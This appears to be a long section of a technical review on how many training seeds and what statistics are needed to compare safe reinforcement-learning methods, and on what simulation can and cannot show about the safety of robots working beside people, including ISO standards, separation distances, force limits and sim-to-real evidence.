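Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks with more seeds. They trained all eight methods in CRAX with 20 seeds on each of the eight Level 1 tasks, then calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final reward and cost. The interval's half-width averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They considered the gains beyond five seeds small on most tasks and used ten in their main comparison.

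An interval of ±22% is still too wide for many comparisons. Suppose one method averages 100 and another 120, each with an interval of ±22% from five seeds. If these are standard t intervals, the p-value for the difference is about 0.15, so the apparent 20% improvement could easily be due to chance.

The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width was around 5% for the rolling robot's goal-reaching and circling tasks. It was around 30% for block-pushing, the six-legged robot and the two-legged robot that steps between hazards. For the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

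Three seeds sometimes made the results look more certain than they were. On the arm and block-pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. If one run in ten fails to learn, three seeds will include no failures 73% of the time, and the interval will not reflect the possibility of failure.

Small samples can understate the spread even without such failures. The standard 95% interval is

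mean ± t × s/√n

where n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. The table assumes that results follow a normal distribution. The last column is the probability that s is less than half the true standard deviation.

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, in units of s | Chance of understating the spread by half or more |
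|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 38% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.5 | Less than 0.1% |

### More test episodes don't replace more training runs

Running more evaluation episodes shows more precisely how one trained policy behaves, but not how the next training run would turn out.

*HARP-Bench* tests each policy on 100 evaluation seeds per task, or 3,700 episodes in total. This is enough to estimate ACT's collision rate of 10.2% to within about one percentage point. However, *HARP-Bench* notes that evaluation seeds don't measure variation between separately trained policies. ACT's collision rate could be quite different if it were retrained with a new seed. The Human-Robot Gym experiments do measure this variation because they used five training seeds per agent, but five runs give only a rough estimate.

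*H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, repeats training with different initial networks while keeping the data and the evaluation fixed. This isolates the randomness of training, but it doesn't show how much the results would change with a new set of demonstrations.

The uncertainty in a method's average has two parts:

variance of the average ≈ (variance between policies)/n + (variance between episodes)/(n × m)

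Here n is the number of training seeds and m is the number of evaluation episodes per policy. Raising m shrinks only the second part, while raising n shrinks both.

Safety results can vary widely between seeds. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars with PPO-Lagrangian. On the hardest of three driving tasks, they used ten seeds and tested each policy in 50 episodes. The catastrophe rate, which is the share of episodes with a cost of more than four times the budget, averaged 31.6% but ranged from 14% for the best seed to 60% for the worst.

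The limited number of test episodes can explain only about a quarter of the variance between these ten results. The standard error of the average was 4.1 percentage points. Unlimited testing of the same ten policies would reduce it to about 3.5, while training ten more would reduce it to about 2.9.

### When the same experiment gives a different answer

Tetteh and Fleming also tried a new method, which gives the car a bonus when an image model rates the scene as good driving. They later trained a second set of cars to test a change to this method. The change was never applied in this simulator, so they accidentally repeated their own experiment.

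| Driving task | Catastrophe rate, first set | Catastrophe rate, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3 seeds) | 25.2% (5 seeds) |
| Medium | 28.0% (5 seeds) | 21.2% (5 seeds) |
| Hard | 19.4% (10 seeds) | 27.6% (5 seeds) |

With the first set, the new method appeared to cut the catastrophe rate on the hard task by 12.2 points, from 31.6% to 19.4%. With the second set, the reduction would have been only 4.0 points. None of the differences between the two sets was statistically significant, so chance alone could produce a difference about as large as many published improvements.

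Reusing the same seeds didn't reproduce the results. On the four seeds shared by both sets on the hard task, the catastrophe rates differed by 11.5 points. In a separate racing task, Tetteh and Fleming trained the same configuration twice with the same five seeds. Seed 456 ended with a cost of 21.7 the first time and 13.6 the second. They don't explain why, but their cluster contained several models of graphics processor. Different processors can round numbers slightly differently, and these differences can grow over a million steps.

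### Why cost needs its own statistics

Suppose five training seeds produce policies with average costs of 10, 12, 14, 15 and 60, and the budget is 25. The mean is 22.2, so the method would count as safe in a benchmark that uses only the mean, even though one of the five policies has an average cost of more than twice the budget. The method looks safer still if the benchmark uses the median, which is 14, or a trimmed mean that leaves out the lowest and highest values, which is 13.7.

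A trimmed mean is suitable for measuring how well a method usually works, but it drops the extreme runs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. A robot operates with a single policy, so if one of five training runs produces an unsafe policy, the safer results of the other four do not protect a person working beside a robot that uses it.

The 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 48 is a warning, but it describes the risk poorly because cost can't be negative and no policy in the sample has a cost near 48. Listing all five costs is clearer. The number of seeds over the budget is also useful if it is reported with an interval, since one unsafe seed out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

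A mean cost just under the budget is also weak evidence that most policies are safe, because many constraint-based methods steer the cost towards the budget. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 24.9 on the easiest goal-reaching task, with a budget of 25. If the seeds' costs are spread evenly around that average, nearly half of the policies are over budget.

Small samples can easily miss unsafe runs altogether. If a fraction q of training runs produces an unsafe policy, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1, this is 59% with five seeds and 35% with ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the number of seeds must satisfy

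n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q)

This gives 14 seeds if one run in five is unsafe, 29 if one in ten is, and 59 if one in twenty is.

If a company can test each policy thoroughly before using it, it can reject the policy with a cost of 60, so a bad seed wastes training time but injures nobody after deployment. But if the robot trained near people, it may already have injured someone. Papers should therefore report both final cost and cumulative violation during training separately for each seed.

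A relative improvement can also hide that both methods are unsafe. On Tetteh and Fleming's hard driving task, the new method had a lower catastrophe rate, but all 20 policies from the two methods exceeded the budget of 25, with average costs of 27.1 or more.

### Calculating the number of seeds

To compare the means of two methods, a researcher has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ, and estimate the standard deviation between seeds, σ. The number of seeds per method is approximately

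n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/Δ²

The value of z₁ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms, and is 1.96 for a rate of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of size Δ if it exists. For a power of 80%, z₂ is 0.84. With these values, the formula simplifies to about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

For example, if success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per method. Detecting a 3-point improvement takes 44, and a 2-point improvement takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds needed. The formula slightly underestimates this number when samples are small, so adding one or two seeds is sensible.

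When the methods have different standard deviations, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ². On the hard driving task, the standard deviations were 12.9 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 9.4 for the new method. Detecting a true difference of 12.2 points would take about 14 seeds per method, more than the ten Tetteh and Fleming used. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 80 seeds per method.

If the CRAX intervals are t intervals, a half-width of 22% with five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean for a typical simulated task. By this rough estimate, detecting a 20% improvement would take about 13 seeds per method, and detecting a 10% improvement would take about 50.

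These seed counts quickly become impractical on a physical robot. With one three-hour session per seed, comparing two methods on 16 seeds each would take 96 hours of robot time. Three seeds per method, as in the USB experiment, can reveal a very large effect, but they can't show that two methods are equally good or equally safe.

### When pairing helps

A paired design compares the two methods under matched conditions and analyses the difference within each pair. Pairing helps if the conditions affect both methods in the same way. Suppose results for each method have a standard deviation of 10 points and the paired results have a correlation of 0.8. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100 − 160) = 6.3 points, compared with 14.1 for unrelated runs. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 13 pairs instead of 63 seeds per method.

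Pairing runs by training seed often doesn't make a comparison more precise. Two algorithms that start with the same random numbers soon take different actions, so a lucky seed for one may not be lucky for the other. On the hard driving task, the two methods' results on the ten matched seeds had a correlation of about −0.3, so pairing increased the uncertainty. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.03, while a paired test gives about 0.06. Anyone who chose between these tests after seeing the results could choose whether the improvement was significant.

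Pairing works better when the methods share something that clearly affects both. In tests with a simulated person, every policy could face the same starting positions and the same recorded movements. In experiments with a prior policy, both methods in a pair could start from the same prior policy, with a new one for each pair.

Matched tests require a simulator that reproduces its conditions exactly. Tetteh and Fleming found that their driving simulator changed the traffic each time it reset, even when the scenario number stayed the same. Reusing one simulator also let each episode affect later ones. They fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for every test. Repeated episodes then gave identical results. Another of their simulators couldn't reproduce its starting states, so they ran 200 unmatched episodes per policy.

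### Intervals from resampling

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result might change with a different set of seeds, without assuming a normal distribution. For a comparison of two methods with ten seeds each, the steps are:

1. Draw ten results at random from the first method's seeds, allowing repeats.
2. Do the same for the second method.
3. Calculate the difference between the two averages.
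4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling should draw whole seeds rather than single episodes. For the 12.2-point reduction on the hard driving task, resampling seeds gave an interval from 3.2 to 21.8 points. Treating all 500 episodes per method as independent would give roughly 6.9 to 17.5 points. That interval is too narrow because the 50 episodes from each seed all use the same trained policy, so they are not independent tests of the training method.

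Bootstrapping can't make up for missing data. If all five seeds are safe, every resample will be safe too. With very few seeds, bootstrap intervals may also be too narrow. The easy driving task had three seeds per method. The new method's catastrophe rate there was 18.7 points higher, with a bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 35.3, which excludes zero.

A permutation test gives a more cautious result for the same six runs. It measures how often a random division of the runs into two groups of three would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Two of the 20 possible divisions do, counting the actual one, so the one-sided p-value is 0.10. With three runs per method, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.05, even if every run of one method outperforms every run of the other. With five runs per method, there are 252 divisions and the minimum p-value is 0.004.

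### Many comparisons and lucky checkpoints

Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. CRAX has 24 combinations of task and difficulty. If a new method is exactly as good as an older one and a researcher tests each combination separately at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 71%, assuming the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/24 = 0.002. This controls the overall rate of false alarms, but detecting a difference of one standard deviation then takes about 31 seeds per method instead of 16. Choosing one main comparison before training, such as the average over all tasks, avoids much of this increase.

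Whether a seed stays within the cost budget can also depend on when cost is measured. In one of the two sets of racing runs, three of the five seeds were within budget in the final round of training, but all five were when Tetteh and Fleming averaged the last ten rounds. Either measure is defensible, but a researcher who checks both and reports only the better one overstates the method's safety.

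Picking the best checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, has a similar effect. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and each runs for 50 test episodes. The best of the ten will score about 61% on average, just by luck. The same happens with safety. If all ten have a true collision rate of 10%, there is a 29% chance that at least one will have at most one collision in its 50 episodes, an observed rate of 2% or less.

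Selecting a checkpoint is legitimate if the final test uses new episodes. Selecting the best of several training runs is also legitimate, but the method's step and collision totals then include every run. If a researcher trains five policies for 600,000 steps each and keeps the best, the method has used 3 million steps, and its collision count includes all five runs.

### Unequal tuning can reverse a ranking

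More seeds won't correct a comparison in which one learning algorithm has better settings than another. Tomilin and colleagues based their settings on the defaults of an existing software package, which were tuned for walking and running tasks without safety limits. They then varied one setting at a time on three Level 1 tasks, using three seeds and runs of 300 million steps.

The most striking result came from PPO's clip, the cap on policy changes that FOCOPS doesn't use. The default was 0.3.

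| Method | Block-pushing, clip 0.3 | Block-pushing, clip 0.1 | Arm, clip 0.3 | Arm, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 38.0 | 108.7 |
| PPO with PID control | 31.4 | 81.4 | 48.8 | 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 28.9 | 116.4 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | – | 112.9 | – |

FOCOPS went from first to last on the block-pushing task, and on the arm task it lost its large lead and fell just behind P3O. The tighter clip also brought the average costs of all three PPO-based methods within the budget on the arm task, where P3O's fell from 32.2 to 22.1. On the block-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian was just within the budget at 24.9, while the PID method (25.1) and P3O (25.9) were slightly over.

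FOCOPS might catch up if its settings were better tuned. In a separate set of longer runs, weakening its penalty for changing the policy raised its block-pushing return from 52.8 to 71.2 without exceeding the cost budget. Giving every method the same settings would also be unfair. When a shared setting that encourages varied actions was raised from 0.005 to 0.02, returns on this task more than doubled for the three PPO-based methods but fell from 50.3 to 29.3 for FOCOPS.

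Three seeds are enough to detect a threefold change in return that appears in three methods, but not to rank the settings precisely. With the default settings and 500 million steps, P3O averaged 31.4 on the arm task in the tuning experiment and 98.6 in the main comparison, which used ten seeds. The other three methods also scored lower in the tuning experiment, so chance may not be the only reason for the gap.

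In CRAX, tuning affected return much more than safety. The costs of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and FOCOPS stayed close to the budget under most settings, but the racing task was an exception. On that task, Tetteh and Fleming's new method had an average cost of 22.1. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 10.7 with matching settings and two seeds, and 108.6 with fewer policy updates and three different seeds. The new method's cost was therefore about twice that of the first baseline and a fifth that of the second. No policy completed even the first stage of the course, so Tetteh and Fleming drew no conclusion about safety from this task.

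Tuning also uses experience that learning curves don't show. For each PPO-based method, the main tuning experiment in CRAX tested 11 combinations of settings with three seeds. This took about 10 billion steps per task, 20 times as many as a single training run in the main comparison. On a physical robot, those steps would take up robot time and could cause accidents.

### A protocol for a robot working near people

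In the experiment proposed above for Human-Robot Gym, 30 seeds for each of the three versions of the learner would make 90 runs of a million steps, or about 19 days on ten processor cores. That would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one unsafe run if one in ten is unsafe. It would also give about 80% power to detect a difference of three quarters of a standard deviation between two versions. A fair comparison could follow these steps:

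1. Before training, write down the main comparison, the cost budget, the smallest difference that matters, and the part of training that counts as final performance.
2. Tune each version with the same number of settings and environment steps. Use separate seeds for tuning, and report the steps and collisions it took.
3. Train all 30 seeds per version without stopping early because the results look good. Record the software and hardware as well as the seed numbers.
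4. Test every final policy in the same 100 episodes, with the same human movements and starting positions. Use different episodes to choose checkpoints.
5. For success and learning speed, report the average difference between versions with an interval based on whole seeds.
6. For collisions and cost, publish the result of every seed, both during training and afterwards. Report the worst seed and the number over the budget, and don't trim the average. Even if none of the 30 is unsafe, the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence).
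7. List every run that crashed or was left out, with the reason. Tetteh and Fleming found that one run had saved only its untrained starting policy. Including it would have raised that method's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1.

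## What can simulation show about the safety of a robot working beside people?

Simulation can show that a robot is dangerous, and often why, but it can't show on its own that a robot is safe enough to work beside people. Serious accidents have to be extremely rare, and simulated people, sensors and contacts differ from real ones. Justifying deployment also requires measurements on the physical robot and a safety system that works whatever the policy does.

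### Finding dangerous behaviour early

In simulation, researchers can have a virtual person reach in front of a moving robot arm thousands of times without hurting anyone. They can also compare two designs in exactly the same situation.

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 scenarios by adding dangers to ordinary manipulation tasks, such as hot cookware near the robot's path or a tighter limit on force. They could change the scene, the instruction or the camera image separately. Changes to the scene and the image reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did. They also recorded how long the robot spent in a warning zone around each hazard. This measure distinguishes a robot that takes an early detour from one that repeatedly passes close to a hot pan, even if neither touches it. Near misses are more common than accidents, so measuring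 them can show a difference between designs in fewer episodes.

Simulation also makes it practical to check every step of a run against safety rules. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for household tasks without people. Policies trained on its demonstrations broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs. Policies without that training looked safe in about 80% of runs, but in at least half of those runs the robot never touched a relevant object. When it did touch one, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. A safety score can therefore mislead unless researchers also report how often the robot attempts the task.

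### What zero collisions can prove

One realistic collision in simulation may be enough to reject a design, but a lack of collisions is much weaker evidence that the design is safe. After n independent episodes without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

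After 100 episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could still be 3%. Episodes in *HARP-Bench* last roughly 4 to 30 seconds. If the average is 15 seconds, a robot working continuously completes 240 episodes an hour, and at a 3% rate it would have about seven collisions an hour.

The same rule works for time. If a robot causes no harm in T hours, the rate could still be 3/T per hour.

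| Experience without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 100 episodes of 15 seconds | 7 per hour |
| 3,700 episodes of 15 seconds | 1 per 5 hours |
| One robot for 2,000 hours, about a working year | 1 per 670 hours |
| 100 robots for 2,000 hours each | 1 per 67,000 hours |
| 3 million hours | 1 per million hours |

Showing that a robot causes at most one harm per million hours would take 3 million hours without any harm, or 342 years of continuous operation. A single harm in that period would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

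A simulator can produce that much experience. *HARP-Bench* renders scenes with a moving person about 4.5 times faster than real time on one graphics processor. At that speed, a thousand processors would take four weeks to render 3 million hours, not counting the time the policy takes to compute its actions.

Testing rare situations separately can save most of this effort. Suppose a person lunges towards the robot in one episode out of 10,000. If the robot has no collisions in 3,000 simulated lunges, its collision rate during lunges is at most about 0.1%, so lunges cause at most about one collision in 10 million episodes. Reaching the same bound with ordinary episodes would take 30 million of them. However, researchers need to know how often people lunge, which they can only learn by observing real people.

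All these bounds apply only to situations the simulator generates. Suppose the simulation is accurate for 99% of a robot's working hours, and the robot causes no harm in them. In the other 1%, people do things the simulation leaves out, such as leaning across the arm to catch a falling part, and the robot injures someone once per 1,000 of those hours. The overall rate is then ten injuries per million hours, and more simulation would not reveal it. Similarly, if the simulator replays the same few recordings a million times, the bound covers only slight variations on those movements.

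### What the standards require

The main safety standard for industrial robots has two parts, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO (2025) describes as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the whole application, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal. The distinction matters because the same arm may be fairly harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a blade. A benchmark evaluates a policy, which is only one component of such an application.

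Part 2 doesn't apply to healthcare, consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, or lifting people. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that pours drinks at home or helps a patient dress, although its methods may still be useful.

The new Part 2 includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with people. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a member of ISO's robotics committee describes the main requirements. They include limits on force and pressure and a reliability level for each safety function, such as an emergency stop. Designers can use the default levels or justify different ones with a more thorough risk assessment.

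In the European Union, machinery that follows the standards is also presumed to meet the legal safety requirements they cover, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). The current list of recognised standards lapses on 20 January 2027, when a new machinery regulation replaces the current directive.

### Calculating a protective distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it. In the simplest case, a hand moves towards the robot at 2 metres per second and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The hand covers 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking when the hand is at least 0.6 metres away.

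The robot also moves while it brakes, and the sensors need time to detect the person. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* gives the full formula for the protective separation distance:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

- Sₕ is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- Sᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
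- Sₛ is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a body part can get into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* calculates the first three terms from speeds and times. For example, a robot might be moving towards a person at 1 metre per second when the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot then slows evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. A person moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. Adding 0.1 metres for C and 0.05 metres for measurement errors gives 1.2 metres, twice the simple estimate.

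Slowing down reduces this distance, mainly because a slower robot stops sooner. If the robot moves at 0.25 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to about 0.59 metres.

*HARP-Bench* instead counts the time that the robot spends within 10 centimetres of the person, whatever their speeds. At 2 metres per second, a hand covers 10 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, which is one step of the benchmark's recordings. The threshold is therefore far too short to protect someone from a moving arm, and it also penalises a robot that has stopped safely close to a person. The developers say that the threshold is "not a standard-prescribed protective distance" and doesn't establish compliance. It is still useful for comparing policies, but a benchmark could follow the standard more closely by calculating the required distance at every step and counting how often the robot comes closer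 than that.

### Limits on force and pressure

Power and force limiting permits contact, so the distance formula doesn't apply. Its limits depend on the body part and on whether the person can move away. Pushing an upper arm aside is a transient (brief) contact, while trapping a hand against a table is a quasi-static contact, in which the force can continue. *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation* used the limits in ISO/TS 15066, which cover 29 body parts, to check a simulated arm at each point along its path. Simulation is useful here because it can identify the most dangerous points before anyone measures them on the physical robot.

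The safety of a contact depends on pressure as well as force. A force of 50 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre, but on half a square centimetre it produces 100. In ContactRL, the simulated hand was a flat plate and the safety limit was a force of 50 newtons, so a policy could meet the limit in simulation and still apply too much pressure with a narrow edge.

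Meeting the limits does not guarantee painless contact either. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 does not allow stress beyond the onset of pain. But *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* found that people began to feel pain below the specification's limits. They reached the most pain they could bear at values above the limits, and even then only a few had minor bruises. The limits therefore seem better at preventing injury than pain.

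### How reliable does a stop have to be?

A robot that should stop at 1.2 metres is dangerous if the stop fails. The standards therefore assign each safety function a performance level, from a (the lowest) to e. IBF Solutions lists level d as the default for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects someone too close. According to Certifico, level d corresponds to 0.1 to 1 dangerous failures per million hours.

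The figure covers only the safety function, not the policy's mistakes, and it is not a limit on injuries. A failed stop can injure someone only if they are nearby, and a person can still be injured when the stop works if the camera doesn't detect them.

Engineers calculate such low rates from the failure rates of components and from how the system detects and handles faults, because demonstrating them by testing would again take millions of hours. Suppose a stop has two independent channels, either of which can halt the robot. If each fails once per 10,000 hours and the system detects and repairs every failure within an hour, both will fail in the same hour about once per 100 million hours. If a single fault, such as a power surge, could disable both channels, this estimate would be far too optimistic.

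No comparable calculation exists for a neural network that has learned to avoid people. Its errors come from unfamiliar situations rather than worn parts, and two networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake. These are strong reasons to base the safety case on a separate stopping system instead of the network's collision record.

### Where simulation differs from the workplace

Contact is hard to simulate because motion changes abruptly when a robot touches something. Zhang and colleagues point out that commanding a robot to a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces. If a surface pushes back with 20 newtons per millimetre, a position error of 2 millimetres produces 40 newtons and one of 5 millimetres produces 100. So a simulator can be accurate enough to predict whether the robot finishes its task but not whether it hurts someone.

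A learner can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot trained to move people from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so some policies pushed hard against it to help with the placement, which would have tipped over a real chair. The researchers noticed this and enlarged the simulated chair's collision shape, and the physical robot then stayed clear of the chair.

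The simulation also used an ideal formula for the forces in the robot's joints, while the physical robot had a built-in controller whose exact equation the researchers didn't know. As a result, the joint forces differed substantially, and the same movement can press harder on a person than it did in simulation.

**Missed detections and delay** can make a policy react too late. A simulator often gives the robot the person's exact position, but a box may hide a person's hand from a real camera. Even with perfect detection, if the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 3 metres per second, every extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 30 centimetres to the required distance between them.

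Human reactions are probably the hardest part to reproduce, since most simulated people barely respond to the robot. Designers can add realistic reactions that they know about, but they need to observe real people to learn how common those reactions are and which others they have missed.

### Does simulated safety carry over to real robots?

In the most direct test, Peng and colleagues ran three policies on a physical arm and in roughly matching simulated scenes. They used two types of task, each under normal and changed conditions, and ran each of the 12 combinations 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the arm.

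| Measure | Correlation between simulated and physical rates |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Success without breaking a safety rule | 0.88 |
| Breaking a safety rule | 0.09 |

Simulation predicted well which policies would succeed, but violation rates in simulation barely predicted those on the physical robot. Some accidents did occur in both settings. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer. For these policies, simulation was better at revealing types of failure than at measuring how often they happen.

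Peng and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer. The simulated and physical rankings matched for success without a violation, but that measure depends heavily on whether a policy can do the task at all. For violations alone, the simulation put one policy clearly ahead of another in six comparisons, and the physical results agreed in only two of them.

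The low correlation is uncertain because, with 12 data points, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.6. The physical scenes also didn't match the simulated ones exactly, and a human operator judged violations in the physical scenes while software judged them in the simulated ones. A closer match might produce better agreement.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), researchers trained a wheeled robot's policy to limit its worst outcomes, then calculated which movements the policy could produce. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in 500 physical trials in a laboratory that matched the simulation. The safety rate hardly changed, at 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% in the physical trials.

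The difference between these two studies may come from the type of task. The wheeled robot only had to stay clear of obstacles, and a cautious policy can leave enough room for small errors in steering or sensing. The arm had to touch objects, so it had much less room for error. If this is right, simulated results should be more trustworthy for a robot that keeps its distance from people than for one that hands them tools. Neither study included people, though, so this remains a guess.

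### Training for an uncertain reality

Domain randomisation, a common way to prepare a policy for the real world, trains the policy in many simulators with different physics. The usual version limits only the average penalty for unsafe behaviour across the simulators, so a policy can meet this limit even if it would be dangerous in some conditions, such as on a slippery floor.

SPiDR, a method that As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, introduced, makes the robot avoid situations in which the simulators disagree. At each step, it uses the cost

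c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a)

Here c is the ordinary cost of action a in state s. The disagreement v is the variance of the simulators' predictions of the next state, summed over all parts of the state, and λ sets its weight. Suppose four simulators predict that a robot will end up 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02 metres from a wall. The variance is 0.0002, so with λ = 10 the extra cost is 0.002. If they predict 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 metres, the extra cost is 0.2, a hundred times as much. This penalty favours policies that choose more predictable movements.

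As and colleagues prove that the policy's expected cost stays within the budget on the real robot if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. Small errors matter a lot because they can affect every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the error per step by 99, and again by a factor for how sharply future cost changes with the robot's state. Nobody can know the true error without data from the real robot, so the guarantee depends on choosing λ well.

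As with learned models, the disagreement can also be too small if all the simulators leave out the same thing. But in a purely simulated race car test, SPiDR was the only method to stay within the budget when the training simulator lacked some of the effects in the test simulator.

SPiDR also worked on two physical robots, a small race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. Each policy was trained only in simulation, then tested five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware. SPiDR's caution also improved performance on the car, because the policies trained with ordinary randomisation often drove too fast and overshot the target.

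On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while an earlier robust method with its default settings completed only about 12%. This is good evidence that SPiDR is better than the earlier method with those settings, but weak evidence that its accident rate is low. A policy that completes ten trials without a fall could still have a true fall rate as high as 26%.

*SafeLoop* (2026) tested a system of two networks on two physical arms. One network estimates risk from camera images, and the other decides when to move the arm back to an earlier safe position. The decision network transferred from simulation unchanged, but the risk network needed extra training on labelled images from the real robot. Across three household tasks with 25 runs each, hazards fell by about 78% and the success rate stayed about the same.

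Most of the hardware evidence, including that from SOOPER's race car, comes from tests without people. ContactRL's handover trials involved people, but the arm had a shield.

### Can a shield carry safety across the gap?

A shield like the one Thumm and Althoff tested can avoid many of these problems because its safety proof holds whatever the policy does. If a policy trained in simulation acts strangely on the physical robot, the shield would stop the arm more often, so the robot would work more slowly instead of injuring people.

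The shield's safety proof depends on the robot's stopping time, the sensors' accuracy and people's maximum speed, so someone has to check these values in the actual workplace. If the assumed stopping time is too short, testing the shield in a simulator that uses the same value will not reveal the error.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that reaction times have to include the slowest possible computation and allow for hardware faults. If a camera system usually takes 60 milliseconds but occasionally takes 200, the shield has to allow for 200 or stop the robot whenever a result is late.

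Counting successful tests isn't enough to validate these assumptions either. If 300 test stops all take less than 0.3 seconds, up to 1% of future stops could still take longer. Engineers therefore need to test the worst conditions they can identify, such as the heaviest load at full speed with worn brakes, and add a safety margin. The robot can also measure each stop during normal work and slow down if its brakes get worse.

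A shield also protects only against the dangers in its model. An arm that stops in time may still drop a heavy part on someone's foot, and a person may cut a hand on a stationary blade, so the risk assessment has to include the tool, the load and the layout of the workplace.

On balance, a verified shield is a better basis for safety than a policy's simulated record, because it relies on a few measurable quantities rather than an open-ended judgment about how the policy will behave. Human speed is the hardest of these quantities to establish, since no test can prove that nobody will ever move faster than the limit.

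### Building up the evidence in stages

A sensible path to deployment starts with tests that can't hurt anyone and exposes people only after the robot has passed them.

| Stage | What to measure | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Dangers from the robot, tool, load and workplace | A serious danger has no protection |
| Simulation | Types of failure, near misses and shield interventions, with many training seeds and rare human movements | The robot hits someone when the shield should have stopped it |
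| Physical robot with nobody in reach | Stopping times, sensor delays, contact forces and responses to deliberate faults | A measured value is worse than the one assumed |
| Supervised trials with volunteers | Human reactions and near misses, starting at low speed | People move in ways that earlier tests left out |
| Limited use at work | Interventions, near misses and injuries per hour | Rates rise, or someone changes the policy, tool or layout |

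In the physical tests without people, instruments can replace a hand or an arm. Tests with volunteers should come later, and the volunteers need protection. In the study behind *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, for example, an ethics committee approved the contact tests, and the volunteers gave written consent and were insured against injury.

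A few physical tests can correct the results of many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, a method that repeats some simulated tests on a physical robot and uses the difference in results to correct the simulated average. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated tests. In 50 of those tests, it succeeds 44 times in simulation but 38 times on the physical robot, a difference of 12 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

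If the simulator and the robot gave different results in only six of the 50 pairs, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the physical tests alone. Adding the simulation then reduces the error about as much as 36 extra physical tests would. This gain disappears if the simulator doesn't predict which physical tests will fail, and it may well not predict safety violations. If none of the 50 physical tests causes harm, they provide very little information about harms that occur once in a million hours, and the method can't make up for that.

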